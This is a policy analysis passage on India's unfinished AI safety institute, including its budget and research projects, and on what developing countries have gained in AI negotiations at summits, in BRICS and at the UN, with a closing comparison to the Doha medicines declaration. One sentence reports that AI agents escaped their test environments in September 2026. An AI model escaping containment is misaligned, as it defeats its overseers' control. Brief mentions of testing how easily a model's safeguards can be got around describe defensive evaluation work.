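The January announcement, the guidelines and the February explainer give no director, headcount or address for the institute. Ray calls it "virtual", with separate cells carrying out particular tasks, which would explain the lack of an address. The Mission has its own adviser on Safe and Trusted AI, Kalika Bali, who sat on the committee that drafted the guidelines, as did several officials. But nobody on the committee's list of members holds a post at the institute. That would be odd if the institute had a director by then, since the committee was deciding what the institute should do.

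A division of Digital India Corporation, a government-owned company under MeitY, runs the IndiaAI Mission. Safety was a small part of the Mission's original plan, as its budget shows. The five-year figures below are from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). A crore is ten million.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
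|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Data sets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety pillar's budget is ₹20.46 crore, a little over $2 million, and the Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency. Dividing the pillar's budget equally among the 13 current projects would give each about ₹1.6 crore over five years and leave nothing for a secretariat. CERT-In, the government team that responds to cyberattacks, has ₹269 crore for 2026–27 alone, and told the parliamentary committee it was short of staff. Britain gave its AI taskforce roughly fifty times the Indian pillar's budget, though India's lower salaries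 would narrow the gap in how many people each could hire.

The cabinet approved the Mission's budget before the government had planned an institute, so MeitY could have found more money for the institute since. The Mission as a whole has not run out of money. According to PRS, an Indian organisation that analyses legislation and budgets, it spent ₹19 crore in 2024–25. The government expected it to spend ₹800 crore in 2025–26 and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. These three years add up to less than 18% of the Mission's five-year budget.

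PRS compares the 2026–27 budget with the revised figure for 2025–26 and reports a 25% increase, while the parliamentary committee compares it with the much larger original figure and reports a 50% cut. The committee also asked the ministry to explain why the Mission had spent so little. A secretariat of 20 or 30 people would cost a tiny fraction of the unspent money, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to have delayed the institute.

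### The 13 projects

The Mission chose eight projects in 2024. Most are at public technology institutes (IITs, IIITs and NITs). The government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) takes part in three.

| Who runs it | What it studies |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning in generative models |
| IIT Roorkee | Artificial data that reduces bias in data sets |
| NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in healthcare systems |
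| Defence Institute of Advanced Technology and Mindgraph | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and TEC | Machine learning that protects privacy |
| IIIT Delhi and TEC | Nishpaksh, a tool for assessing whether a model is fair |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source kit for auditing algorithms with public participation |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and TEC | Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of language models |

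Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If a developer discovers that a medical chatbot was trained on stolen patient records, retraining could cost millions of dollars, so an engineer might try unlearning instead. A tester would then have to check that the model doesn't still reveal the records when a question is rephrased or asked in another language.

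A second call for proposals covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing and deepfake detection. The Mission selected five projects from this call in 2025, three of which detect deepfakes. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras run one, IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service run another, and IIT Kharagpur runs the third, which focuses on fake voices. Digital Futures Lab and Karya, a company that collects language data, are measuring gender bias in language models for farming. The company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad are building Anvil, a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses.

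These subjects suit a human-centric idea of safety, especially bias, privacy and deepfakes. They don't include job losses, which The Hindu's 2024 article recommended that an institute study, or loss of human control, although the guidelines list it among six main categories of AI risk. Judging by their titles, most of the projects build tools that developers can use on their own systems. Track-LLM, ParakhAI and Anvil come closest to what a safety institute does, because an outsider could use them to examine a developer's model.

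Official accounts give the projects' titles and institutions but no results. In March 2026 New India Samachar still described the tools and frameworks as under development. Vatsa, who complained in October that India had no safety benchmark, teaches at IIT Jodhpur, which takes part in two of the projects. Shrivastava's total of 13 matched Ray's from a year earlier, so the programme had not grown while the government prepared to set up the institute.

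### Tests, agreements and the network

MeitY's announcements, the guidelines and the February explainer report no Indian test of a frontier model and no agreement giving the institute access to one. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard in September that India's immediate need was the ability to test AI systems independently, rather than another set of principles.

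India could have started testing without such an agreement. When Vaishnaw announced the institute, he also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model could run on Indian servers after security checks. The release does not say who would do the checks or whether they would publish the results. The checks would have been a good first job for the institute. Using the thousands of processors the Mission already had available, testers could have measured how DeepSeek's model handled Hindi and Telugu, how easily they could get around its safeguards, and whether it wrote insecure code.

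The committee wrote that the institute should "anchor" India's participation in the international network of safety institutes, but India has still not joined. The unfinished institute may not be the main reason, because Kenya joined the network and contributed to its joint tests when Africa had no dedicated AI safety institute. A government can therefore take part without a large or legally separate institute, but it needs an office with staff to do the work.

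### Adviser or regulator

O'Brien asked the ministry about the main dispute over the institute's design. Two months earlier, Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a New Delhi think tank, had argued for an advisory role in *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024). The institute would help officials and companies understand the risks of using AI in particular fields, such as healthcare and finance. Companies might also be franker with an adviser, and an institute without powers would avoid conflict with the ministries and regulators that already have them.

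The guidelines mostly follow this approach, but they do not completely separate advice from enforcement. The committee wanted the institute to issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI and to send "updates on industry compliance" to a new AI Governance Group of senior officials and regulators. If a bank told the institute that its loan model had failed a fairness test, the institute could report the failure to this group, which includes the bank's supervisor, the Reserve Bank. The institute would need a clear rule about what it may pass on, or companies would soon treat it as a regulator.

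Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants a regulator "with actual teeth" for frontier and high-risk AI. He told Business Standard that it should be independent and able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay a release. Padmanabhuni specialises in AI testing, so compulsory tests would probably help his business. But he is right that an advisory body can do very little when a company refuses to cooperate.

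Mangalwedhe prefers voluntary rules for models and binding rules for their use in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He points out that India mostly uses models built elsewhere, and he would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier model or an AI system caused widespread harm in the country. This division would suit an institute without powers, which could design a test for loan models that the Reserve Bank could then require banks to use. It would protect Indian banks less well against criminals who attack them with a foreign model, because the banks would not have chosen to deploy that model.

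### One body or a network of universities

The hub-and-spoke design has practical advantages. India's AI researchers already work at universities across the country, and a single office in Delhi would not easily find testers for Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Existing laboratories can start without waiting for a new building. Sahiba wanted the spokes to include startups, large companies and civil society as well as universities, so that people with different experiences of AI could help decide what to test.

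A network is much less useful if its hub has no staff. If a developer offered India ten days with an unreleased model, somebody would have to sign the confidentiality agreement, put the model on secure machines, recruit speakers of several languages and decide which findings were urgent. Universities could help, but the work needs a central team because 13 research groups with separate grants could not do it. Sahiba's version of the design included good funding and leading researchers on the staff, so even its supporters wanted more than a list of projects.

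### Inside the ministry or independent

A government institute has better standing with foreign governments and can handle classified information. The committee wanted India's proposed AI incident database to include classified intelligence about cyberattacks and disinformation, which the government would not share freely with a university or a campaign group. MeitY could also fund a permanent team more reliably than a foundation could.

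But MeitY also promotes AI, and one of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The IndiaAI Mission, which is supposed to incubate the institute, has nearly a hundred times as much money for developing Indian models as for safety. If the institute found that EKA-1 or Dhīr, which the Mission supported, gave dangerous medical advice in Telugu, it would have to embarrass its parent organisation. Its task of developing law enforcement tools creates a similar problem, because it might later have to assess whether police were using them fairly.

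MeitY could reduce these conflicts without waiting for a new law. It could require the institute to publish the results of every completed test within a fixed period, leaving out details that would help attackers, and let university partners publish their findings without approval. It could also give the director a fixed term. Other governments would have more reason to trust the institute's tests if it had publicly criticised an Indian model.

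### The autumn of 2026

Calls for stronger institutions grew in September, after reports that AI agents had escaped their test environments. The September opinion article in Hindustan Times looked to Indian legislation for a solution. The newspaper's October opinion article called for a safety institute, more than 20 months after the minister had announced one. Business Standard reported that the government still saw no reason to slow the country's AI efforts.

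India's position on legislation then changed quickly. The 2025 guidelines had concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage and left new laws to the long-term part of their plan. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said the "time has come" to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would form the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). In such a framework, engineers build legal requirements into a system's design. For example, a data-sharing service might be unable to release a person's records without a digital token that proves consent.

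Vaishnaw's priorities were close to those of human-centric safety. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists them as safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusivity and limits on harm. On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that the consultation paper would appear in the coming weeks (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

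The ministry had still not published the paper on 6 December, a month after the deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, and mentions global concerns about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible, because AI advanced very quickly that autumn and a paper written in October could have looked out of date by December. The 2025 guidelines had tasked the missing institute with assessing emerging risks for policymakers, and a working team could have told MeitY which of the new developments affected Indian banks or hospitals. When MeitY does publish the paper, it could finally answer O'Brien's question about whether the institute will advise or regulate.

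## What developing countries have obtained in AI negotiations since 2023

A government can negotiate without a finished safety institute, and developing countries have spent three years asking for a part in AI governance at summits, in BRICS and at the UN. What they have obtained is harder to judge. Officials tend to count a sentence in a communiqué as a success, and a host can claim credit for almost anything that somebody announces in its conference hall. Five questions help to separate influence from attendance:

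- What did developing countries ask for?
- Did a text or a new body result?
- Does it bind anyone?
- Did money follow?
- Would it have happened anyway?

The deciding question is often whether the result would have happened anyway. Suppose thirty governments ask for chatbots that work in their languages, and a company releases one a year later. If the company had hired the translators before they asked, the governments got what they wanted without influencing anything. Whether a text is binding matters a little less, because legislators sometimes turn voluntary promises into law, as California did with AI companies' safety frameworks. But those companies had promised specific actions, and legislators can do little with a text that doesn't specify any.

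### The New Delhi declaration

India wanted its February 2026 summit to shift attention from the dangers of AI to its benefits for poorer countries, and the summit's declaration does so. The text published by an Indian embassy (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency, and lists a voluntary scheme for each. For example, a charter promotes access to basic AI resources, and a "Trusted AI Commons" collects testing tools and benchmarks that any country can adapt.

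The governments "take note" of most of these schemes rather than adopting them. Diplomats use this phrase to record that something exists, and the UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that in its own texts the phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the roughly three-page declaration.

The Indian summit's text does not contain the words "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "surveillance". It also omits "human-centric", a phrase India wanted to make its own, which is odd because the prime minister had just presented a human-centric vision of AI in his speech. The Bletchley declaration of 2023, which mostly rich countries signed, did call for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". Job losses come up only indirectly in the Indian text, in a passage on retraining.

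The embassy's version of the list of endorsers names 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The table sorts the countries into the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | States that endorsed | States in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12 | 54 | 22% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 24 | 54 | 44% |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | 23 | 70% |
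| Western Europe and others | 25 | 29 | 86% |

India held the summit on behalf of the Global South, but Western governments were about four times as likely as African ones to endorse its declaration. Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana and DR Congo did not endorse it, nor did Argentina, Barbados, Malaysia, Pakistan or Türkiye, all five of which expressed firm views on AI at the UN seven months later. Some governments may have had practical reasons for not signing, such as having nobody in New Delhi with the authority to do so.

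News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91, so a few may have joined since. So few additions would not change the pattern.

India obtained endorsements that France could not. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an assessment by the African think tank Research ICT Africa, notes that 61 countries signed the Paris declaration in 2025, while Britain and the United States refused. Both endorsed the New Delhi text, along with China and Russia. Bringing these governments together took some diplomatic skill, but the text also required very little of them. The day after the leaders met, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government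 evidently saw no conflict between that position and endorsing the declaration.

### What African and civil-society observers thought

Research ICT Africa welcomed the wider participation and the attention to digital divides, but called the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It found little in the text about how to close gaps in infrastructure, compute or capital, and the promise to "democratise" AI is hard to keep unless those gaps close. It also regretted that middle powers had formed no new coalition. The earlier summits in Seoul and Paris, both hosted by rich countries, produced more new organisations than India's did. Seoul led to a network of safety institutes, and Paris to a coalition on AI's environmental effects that 11 governments joined, including Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco.

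Parts of the assessment are unreliable. It puts the Global South's share of the signatories at 75% and the Global North's at 35%, which adds up to 110%. On the embassy's list, 46 of the 87 signatories are from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The assessment also describes the signatories as committed to adopting frameworks for sovereign AI and digital public infrastructure, but the declaration contains no such commitment.

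Other observers cared more about who took part. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) quotes Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance. She thought holding the summit in the Global South could help stop a handful of countries from setting the rules, because people with time and resources had dominated earlier standard-setting. She also saw the emphasis on useful AI as a "third way", distinct from American innovation and European regulation. But she called the lack of civil society engagement a "democratic deficiency". Several delegates told Devex that the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, where fewer people from different fields could meet.

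Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, a pan-African body for digital policy, was pleased to hear everyone discussing sovereignty, which his organisation had been raising for five years. He added that no African country could build large computing infrastructure, find the talent and raise the funds alone. He proposed that African countries cooperate on these foundations and compete on what they build with them. The New Delhi charter on access also favours cooperation, but it doesn't say where an African government could apply for funding or how much is available.

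Research ICT Africa reports that companies pledged about $250 billion for infrastructure and local research. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, accounted for most of the total with plans for data centres in India. These investments may be very good for India, but they are not a gain for the Global South in general, and both companies had strong commercial reasons to build without a summit. The Paris summit raised far less, $400 million, for a foundation called Current AI, but that money was meant for public-interest projects in more than one country.

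### What companies promised in New Delhi

The summit's most specific result came from companies. At the opening the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026), the signatories include the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as well as leading foreign companies. They made two main promises:

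- to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to develop data sets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that current tests neglect.

Both promises respond to requests from developing countries. A labour ministry in Dhaka that wants to know whether AI is replacing clerks currently has little evidence, and only the companies can see how their customers use AI. The promise about languages addresses the weakness the joint tests found in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

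But leading companies had started on both before February 2026. Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use its models for work since early 2025. OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark of questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, in November 2025. India was a large and growing market for both companies, which probably explains their work more than diplomacy does. The commitments may have persuaded slower companies to follow, and officials can cite them when a company stops.

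These promises are also weaker than what a buyer could demand. A company can keep its promise by publishing a benchmark it chose itself, which doesn't have to measure how often its product wrongly refuses a family's ration claim made in Odia. A district official also can't learn much about their own district from aggregated figures.

### BRICS under an Indian chair

BRICS has a fixed membership and meets every year, so each host can build on what earlier hosts achieved. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. Maiva D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian presidency, reports that it calls for fair and inclusive access and affirms every country's right to develop and use AI, whatever its level of development. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) describes it as the group's first leaders' agreement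 on AI and emphasises digital sovereignty. In their main declaration from Rio, the leaders of BRICS (2025) stressed the statement's importance and welcomed ten partner countries, including Nigeria, Malaysia, Uganda and Bolivia, so the group's texts now have an audience well beyond its members.

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and held more than 400 meetings in 30 cities. NDTV (2026) reports that the statement from the foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May welcomed India's AI summit and committed members to carrying out the 2025 statement on AI. But Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) explains that the ministers could not agree on a joint declaration because they disagreed about the Middle East, and that India issued its own document as host. The AI commitment was therefore in a text that India wrote and the other members did not sign, because of a dispute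 unrelated to AI.

BRICS leaders managed to agree on a joint declaration on 12 September. In its Chinese text, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (BRICS, 2026), they call for developing countries to take a fuller part in global decisions, promise that BRICS will keep voicing the Global South's concerns, and describe the group's work as people-centred. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026), a summary from China's state news agency, reports that the leaders recognised AI's immense opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development.

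The 2025 statement went further by claiming a right to develop AI, which a government can use to argue against export controls or a ban on foreign users. Nobody disputes that AI offers opportunities, so saying so gives a government no such argument. The agency's summary may leave out stronger passages, but an agreement to test models or report accidents would have been news, and the agency mentions none. As chair, India seems to have kept the position Brazil negotiated and added little to it.

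At the summit, South Africa's President Cyril Ramaphosa went further and proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he also asked for human control, "mandatory reporting of serious incidents" and safeguards that grow stronger as models become more capable. He also called for investment in developing countries' own AI. His proposals combine frontier safety with access more neatly than anything in February's New Delhi declaration. The BRICS leaders adopted their declaration on the first day of the summit, and officials negotiate such texts beforehand, so a proposal in a leader's speech had little chance of being included. South Africa can raise it again in 2027, but China will then chair BRICS, and Chinese companies' models would be among the first to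 need evaluating.

In Bengaluru in July 2026, BRICS members made a more practical agreement to work together on technical standards. According to China Daily, it was the group's first joint attempt to shape international AI standards. Public buyers often copy these standards into contracts. In the International Organization for Standardization, each national body has one vote, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes go against it. If 40 countries voted on a standard for testing bias, eleven votes against would block it. BRICS has ten or eleven members, depending on whether Saudi Arabia is counted. The members would all have to take part and agree, which they rarely do. They would also need engineers who can spend years in committees, and poorer countries usually have fewer of them.

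China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, quotes an academic who calls BRICS a "collective spokesperson" for the Global South on AI. The newspaper's evidence is modest, as the China-BRICS AI centre has trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries, an average of fewer than two per country. Under India's chairmanship, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) also issued a joint statement complaining that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability. This complaint is now so common among developing countries that repeating it is no longer an achievement.

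### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

At the UN, developing countries obtained two permanent institutions, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The Secretary-General's advisory body recommended both in 2024, along with a fund. Governments promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that September, and the General Assembly created them by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) places this resolution in a series that includes two from 2024. The United States led the drafting of one, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the other, on building capacity.

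Within four months, the two leading AI powers each brought the General Assembly a resolution that emphasised development, and each sought as many co-sponsors as it could find. This is some of the best evidence that these powers value poorer countries' votes. Developing countries did not have to write either text to benefit from the competition.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. Neither a summit declaration nor a network of safety institutes with one African member can guarantee this kind of balance. The members include Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who led the drafting of India's AI guidelines, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ravindran does not represent the Indian government on the panel, but he brings knowledge of caste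 bias and Indian languages to it.

In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the list of members for the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States therefore cannot veto who sits on the panel. But developing countries cannot take all the credit, since many European and Asian governments also voted for the list and it would have passed with far fewer votes.

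The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It cannot inspect models or require companies to answer questions, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its influence will depend on whether governments use its findings. The UN's climate panel works similarly, and negotiators around the world now cite its reports in their arguments. A finding that models give less reliable medical advice in Amharic would carry more weight from a panel with members from every region than from one university. The panel chose Barbados for its second in-person meeting, in November 2026, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Barbados had asked for a chance to shape the rules, and hosting the meeting is a small step towards that.

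The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every UN member a seat. After the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, its two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, published a summary of what they heard. If Kenya asks for early access to models and such a summary includes the request, no company or government has promised anything, and a government that dislikes the idea need not object. In a negotiated text, each government has to accept the wording, so even a weak compromise can later be quoted back to those who agreed to it.

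This also made the Dialogue easier to create. Governments can use the summaries to find partners. If forty delegations raise the cost of compute in Geneva and again in New York, where the Dialogue next meets on 3 and 4 May 2027, a host will find it harder to leave the subject out. A guaranteed place every year is a gain for states that were in none of the seven initiatives the UN counted in 2024. India's support was useful but hardly essential, since the idea came from the Secretary-General's advisers and had backers on every continent.

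### WAICO and India's absence

China proposed WAICO, its Shanghai-based AI organisation, in July 2025 and founded it a year later. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, counts 29 participating countries, including many BRICS members. The figure fits the 28 countries with which China formed AI partnerships in Shanghai that month, if China itself is also counted. China initially said the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries and align rules and technical standards more closely.

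India did not join the Chinese organisation. The Week suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and both are plausible. India has restricted Chinese apps and investment since the border clash of 2020. It also holds its own Global South summits without China, which may have made it awkward to join a Chinese organisation for the same countries.

India has accepted Chinese-hosted institutions when it received either equal power or a lot of money, so neither the address in Shanghai nor China's involvement can be the whole explanation. India and the other four original BRICS countries founded the New Development Bank in 2014, with its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders put in equal capital and received equal votes, and the first president was an Indian banker, K. V. Kamath. India also joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where China has about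 a quarter of the votes, enough to block the largest decisions. India is that bank's second-largest shareholder and a major borrower.

The experience of the two banks suggests four questions for judging whether WAICO gives developing countries a voice or mainly gives China a venue: whether members' votes count equally, who appoints the head, whether China pays for most of the budget, and whether members can put a subject on the agenda that Beijing would prefer to avoid. A simple test would be for Nigeria or Brazil to propose that Chinese developers submit new models for outside testing in members' languages before release. If members could debate the proposal openly and adopt it, WAICO would be doing more for them than the New Delhi declaration has. If the secretariat quietly dropped it, that would suggest WAICO is mainly a venue for China.

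Earlier Chinese-led work gives some reason for doubt. Zeng and colleagues' report came from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors include experts from Brazil and Sri Lanka, and its co-leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, but every institution in its writing group is Chinese. The network of safety institutes uses Kenyan expertise in a similar way, though a different power does the writing there. The report's opening chapter recommends a global framework centred on the UN and presents China's proposal for WAICO as a contribution to it. The Chinese government has not explained very clearly why a UN-centred system needs a separate organisation in Shanghai.

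Membership may still make sense for a poor country with few diplomats, since China offers training and cheap infrastructure, and joining does not stop a government from working with others. China endorsed India's declaration in February, though India did not reciprocate in July. An African government could take compute from China, public payment software from India and a seat at the UN as well.

The Week warned that India risked isolation by staying out of WAICO, particularly before it hosted the BRICS summit. India has not been isolated so far, since Xi Jinping came to New Delhi and the leaders agreed on a text. Any disadvantage is more likely to emerge slowly. If WAICO's members agree on common standards for testing models, India will have had no part in writing them, and some of the countries it wants to speak for will already have accepted them.

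### Who signed the calls on frontier models

Two appeals in the autumn of 2026 dealt with severe risks from frontier AI. Finland and Norway launched one of them on 21 September. It calls for independent evaluation, tests before release and common standards, and proposes that governments explore an international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix summarise speeches by nine developing countries from that week, and no government announces support for the appeal in these summaries. Twenty-two leaders backed the appeal at its launch. Even if all of them had come from developing countries, they would have represented less than a fifth of the Group of 77's members.

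Poorer countries do not necessarily reject what the Nordic appeal asks for. South Africa had proposed independent evaluation to BRICS nine days earlier, and Pakistan was open to slower development on conditions. Their proposals also include a guarantee of access, money or a share in decisions, which the appeal lacks. The Pakistani and South African governments might reasonably ask who would run the international institution and whether their scientists could use the models it restricts. India would be well placed to put these questions to the Nordic governments because it is on good terms with them and has its own interest in the answers. But Jaishankar's speech that week was instead about each nation's right to build its own models.

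The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which followed on 9 November, is smaller still. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it. The six include France and Canada, so at most four are developing countries. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, can contribute more to this than most governments. A developing country that joined could usefully ask for its banks and hospitals to receive the alerts at the same time as everyone else's, which would require little of the companies.

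The next opportunity for India and its partners may be the G20. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the centre of the British presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union are members. So are Argentina and the United States, whose presence may keep the principles rather general.

### Subjects, rules and money

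Developing countries have had their clearest success in changing what governments discuss. The AI summits moved from severe risks at Bletchley to digital divides in Paris, and then to access, languages and public services in New Delhi. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, and India hosted the one in New Delhi. The subjects of those two summits now also appear in UN resolutions, BRICS statements and the plans of companies that want customers in countries such as Nigeria and India.

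Some of this would have happened anyway. The Trump administration disliked the emphasis on safety, France wanted investment, and companies were looking for new users, so rich countries had reasons of their own to talk less about danger. India's agenda advanced partly because it suited people who did not share its aims. Access and opportunity stayed in the texts because powerful governments gave up nothing by including them, whereas bias, surveillance and wrongful refusals mostly dropped out.

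None of the texts that developing countries led is binding. The only international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI, and lets them choose how to deal with private companies. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but India and African governments did not. The five Latin American states therefore had a chance to shape a binding text, which the larger coalitions have not had, although European governments provided the drafts and most of the negotiators.

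Developing countries have made the least progress on funding. In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to find voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. He published a report on the options, including a global fund, and in New Delhi he gave a target of $3 billion. Seven months later, DR Congo's prime minister was still asking governments to back the proposed fund.

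A $3 billion fund divided equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 would give each about $23 million. That is about ten times what India has budgeted for its entire Safe and Trusted AI pillar. It would buy very little compute, but in a country like Malawi it could pay for years of language testing and a small team to advise ministries on what to buy. Companies could have covered the whole fund with 1.2% of the $250 billion they promised in New Delhi.

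## What negotiations over medicines and climate show about weaker states

Developing countries have tried before to change the rules for things that richer countries owned. Their most ambitious programme, in the 1970s, failed. In 2001 they won a declaration on medicine patents at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and more recently they obtained a climate fund and an opinion from the International Court of Justice. These campaigns suggest when weaker states get what they ask for and how much changes afterwards.

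### From a trade dispute to a health question

The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and gradually obliged most members to grant patents on medicines. India had abolished such patents in the 1970s, and its companies legally made cheap copies of foreign drugs. According to the People's Health Movement's *Access to medicines and TRIPS flexibilities*, developing countries had considerable voting power in the UN's intellectual property organisation, so the United States pushed the subject into trade talks, where it had more influence than anyone else. The US preference for discussing AI with China in trade talks therefore has a precedent.

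TRIPS allows governments to issue compulsory licences, which let a local firm make a patented drug without the owner's permission as long as the owner is paid. Many governments were unsure how freely they could use these licences. In 1998 an industry association and dozens of drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. AIDS treatment then cost more than $10,000 a year per patient at Western prices. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. The companies dropped their case that April, after protests in several countries. Forman (2008), in *“Rights” and wrongs*, argues that the case and the outcry transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

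The African Group, made up of the WTO's African members, asked that same month for a special discussion of patents and medicines. In June it and 17 other countries made a joint submission, reproduced in Third World Network's *TRIPS and public health* (2001). India and Pakistan signed it, two years after they fought in Kashmir. India was an important member of this coalition, and its factories made the threat of cheap copies credible, but African governments had started the process.

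The submission's signatories presented a trade dispute as a health question. They pointed out that the WTO has no mandate to set health policy, and concluded that its patent rules must not obstruct governments that do. They also cited recent resolutions from the UN Commission on Human Rights and the World Health Assembly. Neither resolution bound the WTO, but both showed that most governments had already accepted the health argument elsewhere. Non-binding UN texts on AI are therefore worth taking seriously, provided they are specific enough to quote in a later dispute.

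The coalition's demand was narrow. It wanted WTO members to confirm that TRIPS already let them choose their own grounds for compulsory licences and import patented drugs from countries where the patent owner sold them for less. It did not ask the WTO to abolish patents or pay for medicines.

The two sides were still arguing about the declaration's subject shortly before the ministers met in Doha, Qatar, that November. The draft in the Norwegian government's *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha* has both "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health" in brackets as possible titles, and its opening paragraph names only one disease, HIV/AIDS. The final version uses the broader title, "Public Health", and adds tuberculosis and malaria.

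Three things helped the coalition besides its argument. First, it had allies in rich countries, including Médecins Sans Frontières, Oxfam and American AIDS activists, who had disrupted Al Gore's campaign events in 1999 over US pressure on South Africa. Second, after the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the American health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro unless the company cut its price. After that, it was hard to argue that African governments with millions of citizens infected with HIV should respect patents more than the United States did. Third, the United States and the European Union wanted a new round of trade talks, which they could not launch without consensus. Lewis reported for SciDev.Net, a science news site, that failure to agree on medicines had threatened the outcome of the whole meeting.

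### What the Doha Declaration changed

WTO ministers agreed on 14 November 2001 that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. Their *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) also confirmed that each member may decide when to issue a compulsory licence and what counts as a national emergency. The poorest countries received extra time, until 2016, to start protecting drug patents, and the WTO later extended this deadline to 2033.

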